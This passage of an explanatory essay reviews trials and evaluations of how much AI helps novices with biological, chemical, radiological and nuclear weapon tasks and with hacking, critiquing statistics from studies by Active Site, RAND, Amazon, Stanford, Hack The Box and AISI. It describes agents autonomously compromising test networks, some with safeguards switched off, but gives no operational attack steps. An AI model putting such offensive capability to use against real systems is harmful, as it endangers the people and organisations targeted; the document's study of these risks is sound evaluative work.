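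Money spent on one threat also can't be spent on others. Responding to the ransomware paper, Beaumont said that break-ins still mostly began with stolen credentials and unpatched devices (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). A firm that believed AI drove 80.83% of ransomware attacks, and bought special defences against it while leaving old software unpatched, would have made itself less safe. The paper's recommendations did include automatic patching, however, which is worth having regardless of how many attacks AI drives.

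## Controlled trials in biology and other mass-casualty domains

Readers of a well-run trial have fewer hidden choices to guess at than readers of a vendor's demonstration. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. They have run such trials, and some less strictly controlled ones, on tasks related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI has sometimes helped people a great deal with answering questions and writing plans, but its benefits in the laboratory have been small or too uncertain to measure.

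### Randomisation, blinding and registration

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The research non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks. About half could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

An independent statistician assigned the participants to the two groups using a public source of random numbers. If people had chosen their own group, the more ambitious might have picked AI, and the effect of their ambition would have looked like uplift. Randomisation balances the groups on average, even for traits that nobody measures, such as a steady hand, but small groups can still differ by chance. If four of ten volunteers have a steady hand and the ten are split randomly into two groups of five,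 at least three of the four will land in the same group about half the time. With 153 people, such lopsided splits are rare.

Blinding protects against graders who expect AI to help and so favor its users on borderline results. In this trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them. But participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, and people who know they are going without it may try less hard. Between the second and eighth weeks, the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

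Researchers who register a plan commit to a main outcome before they see the data. Without a plan, they could test many outcomes and report the best one. Even if AI made no difference, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. Hong and colleagues chose success at three core tasks together as their main outcome and found no significant benefit. They did find a significant benefit on a single task among participants who had attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), and a company with a product to promote might have presented that as its main finding.

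Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, but readers can see when they do. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended but before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they could not have picked the new mark to favour one group.

### Early trials of written plans

Most early trials asked people to write a plan for an attack and had experts grade it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise these studies before describing a much larger one at Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

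In its 2024 study, RAND randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The study, which had 15 teams in all, found no significant difference in the viability of their plans (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 64% of the time. But the same result could easily have occurred if AI did help, because the study had little statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists). Even with all 15 teams split evenly between the two conditions, it would have had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, one that lifted an average team above about 90% of teams without AI.

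OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic found no significant uplift that year in a three-group trial with 30 experts. Both companies were testing their own products and stood to benefit from finding little uplift, but one would also expect these results from models far weaker than today's.

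By 2025 Anthropic was reporting larger gains. In a planning trial with eight to ten people per group, those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the ratio was 1.70. Gupta and colleagues classify the trial's statistics as descriptive, meaning Anthropic reported the ratios without testing whether chance could explain them.

With groups this small, chance could explain one ratio and not the other. If the group without AI averaged 25 points out of 100, the ratios would imply averages of 63 and 43 for the AI groups. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on each gap would also be about 25 points. The 38-point gap for Opus 4 would then be clearly above zero, while the 18-point gap for Sonnet 4 would not. Readers need both the ratio and the spread of scores to make this calculation.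 Incomplete reporting is common. Gupta and colleagues note that no developer's report met the criteria of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for describing such tests.

Anthropic's result is more credible because it was inconvenient for the company. It contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues then ran a larger trial of their own.

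### Novices who answered four times as accurately

Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 novices, who worked either with several AI models or with the internet alone. Most of the team came from Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, or SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Their main finding was that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

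The 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. That gain of about 12 percentage points is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The total of 57 participants is less impressive than it looks, because only ten people, all with little scientific background, answered the questions in six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in ability, but it can't show how ten other novices would have done. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, to one condition each for the longer coding tasks.

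The pay may also have affected the baseline. Most people on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by secretly using AI. But they also had little reason to keep trying without it, and they could stop if they had made no progress since their last half-hourly checkpoint.

In its public summary, Scale AI emphasised that novices with AI beat trained experts on several task sets. On one set of virology questions, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. So the comparison doesn't show that a novice with AI knows more than an expert, or would still be ahead if both had the same time and tools.

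AI alone often did better than novices using it. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI scored 49% by itself, while novices with its help scored 25% and would probably have done better by copying its answers. The measured uplift is therefore a poor guide to what practised users could achieve. The gap also suggests that many of the tasks mainly tested the AI's knowledge.

On one long virology task, AI gave novices no uplift. They scored 53% with it and 58% without it, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the scores somewhat less reliable. They had also given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the step where AI would have helped most, finding the right literature. If they are right, the uplift from AI depends heavily on how much of that literature a novice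 has already found.

### Amazon's trial in four domains

Gupta and colleagues' study, from July 2026, shows that a vendor can run a far stronger test than the staged attacks and phishing comparisons in most security marketing. Amazon ran it on an unreleased model with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm whose specialists co-wrote the paper. From more than 2,000 people who registered, the team obtained what it calls "527 usable red teams". It elsewhere calls them 527 participants, so each team was apparently one person. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, and it does not explain the difference.)

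The participants were beginners with no relevant degree. They needed at least one relevant college course, except in the nuclear domain, which had no minimum. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised the same plans with AI on the second. A second group never used AI, and a third used it from the start.

This design measures generative uplift, the improvement when people use AI to write a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift, the improvement when they use it to revise one. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI, and each plan received four to six ratings. The organisers had also removed remarks such as "the LLM told me". The blinding was probably still imperfect, because AI can leave traces in style. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with AI were longer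 and contained more step-by-step lists.

The team had set its threshold for "material uplift" in advance. At least one rating had to improve by 10% or more of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both conditions had to hold for both generative and revisionist uplift. Only the radiological plans met the threshold.

| Domain | People planning with AI from the start | People planning without AI | AI instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift |
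|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 92 | 69% | no |
| Biological | 49 | 90 | 19% | no |
| Radiological | 35 | 85 | 68% | yes |
| Nuclear | 46 | 89 | 26% | no |

Amazon's results separate capability from uplift unusually well. The experts rated the AI's instruction as expert-level about equally often in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as uplift. A company that published only the expert-level ratings could have reported a serious danger in all four domains, since each exceeded that measure's 10% threshold.

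AI may have helped even where the table has a "no", because a strict correction makes false alarms rarer but real effects harder to detect. With the group sizes in the biological domain, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a generative effect of about half a standard deviation. If the correction covered 30 comparisons, the effect would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, and the test could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

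Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised controlled trial, but they don't describe any random assignment. They say they tried to balance the groups by people's earlier experience with AI, but the groups could still have differed in other ways. The measure of revisionist uplift also lacks a control group, because nobody revised a plan without AI. People given another four hours to work on their plans would probably improve them anyway. This flaw could not have produced the radiological finding by itself, because the threshold also required generative uplift.

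A separate measure of reliability has no comparison group without AI. The experts estimated that AI-assisted radiological plans had, on average, a 23% chance of delivering a weapon. Amazon compared this with a threshold of 7%, the success rate of past radiological plots in a historical database (three of 42). The 7% reflects what real attackers did, but the experts rated written plans that nobody carried out, so their ratings can't show how many would have failed in practice.

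Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters after the radiological finding. It reports that the model then passed a retest, but gives no figures. Admitting to material uplift was still against the company's interest, though less so once it could also announce a fix.

Some other developers have used weaker designs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a biological plan using either a model called Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. This comparison is relevant to a release decision, because attackers who can already use Kimi K3 gain only whatever Beam adds. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial could not measure how much either model added to ordinary research. The report acknowledges that the result was not significant and that one outlier affected it, yet it concludes that "neither model offers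 material bio uplift to novice threat actors", which a small sample can't establish. If the outlier was a novice who did unusually well, it deserved more attention than the average, since a single capable attacker may be enough to cause harm.

### Trials in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the work instead of describing it. Their participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and had to work out for themselves which methods and equipment to use. The five tasks were harmless in themselves but called for skills that someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site reports these success rates:

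| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A one-sided test for improvement with AI gave P = 0.759. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

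The trial had less statistical power than its organisers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and had recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Hong and colleagues estimate that this left them a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% with AI. For an 80% chance, they would have needed a little over 300 people in each group.

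The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the main outcome runs from roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. That excludes the 22-point gain the organisers had planned for and the 15-point gain that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted in a companion survey. It still includes a five-point gain, which would be a large change from a baseline of 6.6%.

AI did seem to help participants make progress. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through all the steps and anyone who failed early also missed the later ones. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind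 by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum funded the trial. The Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. It and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and staff at several AI companies advised on the design. A finding of little uplift is convenient for these companies, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding and the registered plan made it hard for anyone to bias the result.

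Two earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a common three-day procedure. Five had the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished and one without it did. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without it. A chemical test confirmed that three of the four and two of the three had made the right product.

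In groups of five, even four successes against one would not have been statistically significant. The experts on hand also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and made any effect of AI harder to see. The laboratory's own research programme paid for the study, and OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT and technical help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer to record in detail how AI changes what people do. In their preparatory work, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Such observations can explain why AI fails to help, and a large trial might miss them. But estimating misuse risk also requires knowing how often people succeed,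 and ten volunteers are too few to measure that, even with close observation.

Anthropic ran its own laboratory trial in 2025, with eight people. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift and reported no statistical test. A trial this small would probably have found no clear evidence of uplift even if AI had doubled the success rate.

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

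A capable AI can complete a written task by itself, but in a laboratory someone has to carry out its instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough for the AI to help. A novice may not recognise a sick cell culture, or know that its appearance is worth mentioning. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two in five participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

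Trained scientists seem to notice a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

Practical skill is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio and RAND went back to the AI conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They concentrated on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right components from a list before doing anything by hand. AI should be able to solve that problem on a computer.

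The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had the right components. Of those, 29 had also chosen a suitable method. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore up to 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

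Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. By a rough calculation, better advice could have raised the uplift on this task to about 1.8, from a measured value slightly below 1. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. If better advice had led all of them to the right components and method, and 41% had then succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes, a rate of 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group.

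That estimate is optimistic, because people who made mistakes on paper may also have been clumsier at the bench, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. The people who completed all three were not typical. If success at each task had been independent, only about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have done so. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because people had to pass the cell-growing task before attempting the virus task, and probably also because the ablest participants did well at everything. Better advice might help average novices with single tasks without enabling many more people to complete all three.

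### Newer models, practised users and experts

The age of the models tested is now the most serious limitation of the laboratory evidence. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors recalls that four new leading models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though he expects later ones to go faster. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work. The mid-2025 result is therefore a useful baseline, but weak evidence that today's models give novices little help.

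Participants may also have used AI badly. They received four hours of general training beforehand, and over the eight weeks the AI group came to find it less helpful. An attacker with months to practise might learn to get more out of it. But participants who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not help much. The METR essay concludes that trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, but that nobody yet knows whether they do.

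The setting could also bias the result in the other direction. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials without attracting attention. They completed simplified tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. A real attacker would face all these obstacles, and AI might help with some of them more than with the bench work the trial measured.

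Safeguards make the studies harder to compare. The models in the Active Site trial ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial comes closer to measuring what an attacker could do with an unprotected model than what an ordinary customer could do. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it counts as having had no difficulty. The analysis also recorded AI refusals for 22% of participants in the condition without AI, which suggests that it contains errors.

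A more basic objection is that most of these trials tested the wrong people. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts because experts could plan an attack without AI, and because developers' safety policies mostly focus on whether a model enables people who otherwise couldn't attack. But trained people are more likely to carry out an attack they start. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts' accuracy also improved more with AI, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.25 for students.

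Suppose AI raises an expert's chance of completing a dangerous project from 20% to 30%, and a novice's from 0.1% to 1%. As a ratio, the novice's uplift is 10 and the expert's is 1.5. But the expert's chance has risen by 10 percentage points and the novice's by 0.9, so it would take about eleven novices to add as much risk as one expert. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would ever try, and no trial can measure that. Trials with experts would at least supply the missing success rates. According to the METR essay, these trials will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

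## Controlled trials and matched comparisons in hacking

In the biology trials, AI helped less once novices had to do the work by hand. Most hacking happens on a computer, so an AI that can run programs may be able to do the whole job for the novice. In 2026, this possibility made one careful trial outdated before it was published.

### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled people to hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's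 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges arranged in three chains, each following an attack from beginning to end.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The gains in finishing whole chains were generally not statistically significant at either skill level.

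An 18-point gain can easily miss significance in groups of this size. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. If 38% of those with AI and 20% of those without it had finished, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points, so AI could have had no effect or almost tripled the success rate. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may even out differences in skill, since novices gained more than technical participants. But the 13-point gap between the two gains combines the sampling errors of four groups, so its margin of error would be about 30 points.

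Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without. These differences were not significant either. The comparison also covers only people who succeeded, and randomisation makes only the full groups comparable. For example, without AI, only the two most skilled novices might finish, in three and four hours. With AI, those two might take one hour and an hour and a half, but two weaker novices might also finish, in six and seven hours. The average time would rise from 3.5 hours to almost 3.9, so AI would appear to slow people down even though it helped all four.

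Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Outside a trial, this might produce more attempts rather than a higher success rate per attempt, because people who would have given up in the first hour without AI would keep going. Participants in a trial have already agreed to try, so a trial could undercount that increase.

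Safeguards also affected the result. Half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. RAND's result is therefore a weaker guide to models without safeguards than the Active Site trial, which ran without safety classifiers.

### The retest with agents

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up that suggested the trial was already out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using its Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Unlike the chatbots in the trial, an agent can run commands itself, read the results and try again. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and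 stepped in only when a process had stalled. People in the trial had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder chains.

After this result, the trial no longer supports a prediction that novices with current AI will fail at such challenges. Its estimate for people with limited skill using 2025 chatbots still stands, because the retest did not repeat that experiment. RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, so the retest can't show how many novices would install it, notice that it had stalled or persist after a refusal. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That inference is reasonable, given how little the researchers contributed, but they did not observe any novices doing so.

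The retest also changed two things at once, since the models were newer and they worked as agents. A 2025 model might have solved some of the harder chains if it could have run commands itself, which would mean the trial underestimated the AI available at the time. The reported time and cost are also slightly too low, because in one case a model built on progress that a different model had left on the target.

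Even so, the retest is better evidence than most vendor demonstrations because the trial supplies a human baseline on the same challenges. The missing piece would be easy to add, since a trial doesn't need 157 people to detect an effect this large. For example, six of ten novices with an agent might finish a hard chain while none of ten without it did. If AI made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. Such a trial could finish in days, before the next model came out.

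### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025 or earlier, and the results appeared nine months later, at the end of May 2026. AISI tracks how fast such results age by estimating a time horizon, the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length of task AI could handle grew almost fourfold between August and May. AISI's estimate three months earlier was a doubling every eight months, which implies only about twofold growth. Newer models have since outpaced both projections.

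A trial that found no significant uplift should lose weight faster over time than one that found a large effect. We can infer little about a model's successors from its failure in 2025, but if a 2025 model succeeded, today's models can almost certainly do the same task unless safeguards or defences have changed.

For this reason, a recent vendor demonstration can be a better guide to current AI capability than an older trial with a better design. If a vendor showed tomorrow that its newest agent could complete a task on which every novice in RAND's trial had failed, it would be sensible to update the estimate of what AI can do without waiting a year for a better study. The trial's control group would remain useful, because what novices can do without AI changes much more slowly than what AI can do. An analyst could take the baseline from the old trial and the capability from the new demonstration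 if both used the same task. This argument doesn't apply to Unit 42's 25-minute attack or XBOW's 40-hour comparison, since both are older than RAND's trial.

### Professionals and agents on one live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses ten working professionals as its human baseline. The team, mostly from Stanford University, had them look for weaknesses in the university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. Several AI agents searched the same network, including the team's own ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model delegates tasks to others. ARTEMIS ran in two versions, one using only GPT-5 and one using a mixture of models. The professionals worked for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16, but the researchers counted only its first ten.

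Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and for the damage it could do.

| Contestant | Rank among 15 | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 25.4 | about $60 |

The people who built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring, so the ranking could depend on how they scored it. On severity alone, the mixed version still comes second, and it comes third on both technical difficulty and the number of valid findings. Any reasonable scoring would place it alongside the strongest professionals in this group.

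The cost comparison is less reliable. In their summary, Lin and colleagues report the second-place finish and then an hourly cost of $18, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost about as much as a human. The $60 is based on an average salary, whereas the participants received $2,000 each for about ten hours. The agents' costs also leave out the researcher who watched them throughout. Model prices and abilities have changed so much since 2025 that none of these figures is a good estimate of what an attacker would pay now.

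Each version was run only once, which is too few to show how much the results would vary, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for statistical tests. The winner had studied the network from outside before the timed test began, so ARTEMIS might have done relatively better if they had competed on equal terms. ARTEMIS also made more false reports. Each version made 11 submissions, of which two were wrong for the mixed version and five for the GPT-5 version, while only two of the ten professionals submitted any wrong findings. Differences in particular skills explain part of the gap between ARTEMIS and the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required working through a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it. But ARTEMIS found one on an older server that people had abandoned when their browsers refused to load the page.

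Two of the other agents, including Claude Code, refused the task and found nothing, so their results reflect their safeguards and can't be used to judge their skill. OpenAI helped fund the study with an unrestricted gift, and some authors worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company, but readers can check the main claims against the published scores and run costs.

People and agents faced the same machines with the same starting access, so the baseline is much better matched than in Unit 42's demonstration. But ARTEMIS was tested only on its own, not with professionals using it, so we can't tell from the study how much it would add to a skilled attacker. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, for people and agents alike. If the agents were noisier than the people, which is plausible for software that ran up to eight searches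 in parallel, normal defences would have hindered them more.

### Hack The Box's contests

Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and sells security training, has data on far more people. In its 2026 contest for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to its report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove agents improved performance, and strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of the points awarded, though people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

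For a direct comparison, Hack The Box uses NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest it held in November 2025. In it, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges. The cover of *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, Hack The Box's briefing for security managers, gives AI's advantage in solve rate as both 3.2 times and 70%, or 1.7 times.

The smaller figure compares solve rates of 27% for teams with AI and 16% for human-only teams, counting only teams that solved at least one challenge. This leaves out 54% of the human-only teams and about 27% of those with AI. Counting them as zeros lowers the rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of roughly 2.7. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the company's averaging method, which divides the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and then takes the mean of those ratios. This gives great weight to challenges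 that few teams solved. For example, if 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve an easy challenge, and 2% and 0.4% solve a hard one, the ratios are 1.2 and 5, with a mean of 3.1. But the AI teams solve only 1.23 times as many challenges on average.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The briefing calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison", but it describes no random assignment. Connecting an agent took effort, so teams that did it may have been more committed than the typical human-only team, and more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing in three days. Comparing only the top 5% of each group should remove many casual entrants, and it reduces the AI teams' advantage to a ratio of 1.69. But that ratio depends on only six AI teams, 5% of 120.

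The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Pogorelec (2026) headlined this result *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The result is weak evidence of a human advantage because there were eight times as many human-only teams as AI-assisted teams. If AI made no difference and every team had the same chance of coming first, a human-only team would have won 89% of the time.

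Published accounts also disagree about speed. The briefing states that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. The briefing uses the median time for each challenge, so a different averaging method may explain the difference. Both comparisons share a weakness with RAND's, which is that they count only those who succeeded. Among the top 5%, the briefing puts AI-assisted teams at about four times as fast. That gap is too large to dismiss as an effect of averaging, though it again depends on about six teams.

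Hack The Box then extends the contest's results to criminals, telling managers that "AI adversaries operate at 2–3x your team's baseline output". The contest included neither criminals nor the managers' own teams. The company also recommends more training for staff at every level, which it sells. Its data are still useful as a record of what self-selected teams achieved with the AI of late 2025, and it published enough of them for readers to recalculate the headline figure.

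### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a whole intrusion. These can be much harder than single challenges. AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's successful retest, completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps in a range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten.

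AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, lasted only one round of testing. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models took over the simulated company's network without human help, although AISI had planted no route for them to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote that he had expected it to last much longer.

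Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model can do the task reliably, because a true success rate below about 74% would be unlikely to produce them. AISI also tested the models and published its results within three weeks, which shows that a public body can keep pace with the vendors when they give it early access. But AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

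The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in some respects. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits that AISI acknowledges. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. It ran automated security software but had no security team to respond to alarms.

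Success on one hardened network also does not mean the models can break into everything. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 30% on medium-difficulty tasks, up from 15%.

The missing security team matters most for slow attacks. If defenders have a fixed chance p of catching the intruder each hour, an attack that takes t hours has a (1 − p)^t chance of finishing undetected. The table shows this chance, using invented values of p, for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and median runs and for GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours.

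| Hourly chance of detection | 5.3 hours | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |

A model that always wins on an undefended range might succeed one time in five against attentive defenders, and a slower model might almost never succeed. We can't tell from the undefended range which row is realistic, since that depends on how much noise the models make and how quickly people react. AI may also make the defenders better, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone miss this effect. They recommend testing against active defenders, although this costs more and the results then depend on the defenders' skill.

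Yet even the bottom row would not mean that companies are safe. At $168 per attempt and a 20% success rate, an attacker would pay at most about $850 in model fees for each success against networks like this one. Many small firms have nobody watching for intruders at night, so an undefended range may be realistic for them in that respect, and their networks are probably less hardened than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. He adds that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably.

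## What records of actual misuse show

Tests on cyber ranges don't involve real criminals, so they can't show whether attacks have risen. Records of real misuse can show that people use AI to do harm, and often how they do it. They are much weaker evidence of how much AI helped, since investigators rarely know what the same attackers would have achieved without it. They also leave out misuse that nobody noticed.

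No single observer sees a whole attack. An AI developer can read an attacker's requests but usually can't see what happened on the victim's network. Investigators who examine that network after a break-in don't have the requests. Police and insurers learn what the victim lost, but often not whether AI was involved. Most published records come from AI developers and security companies, so commercial interest and selective publication also affect them.

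### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

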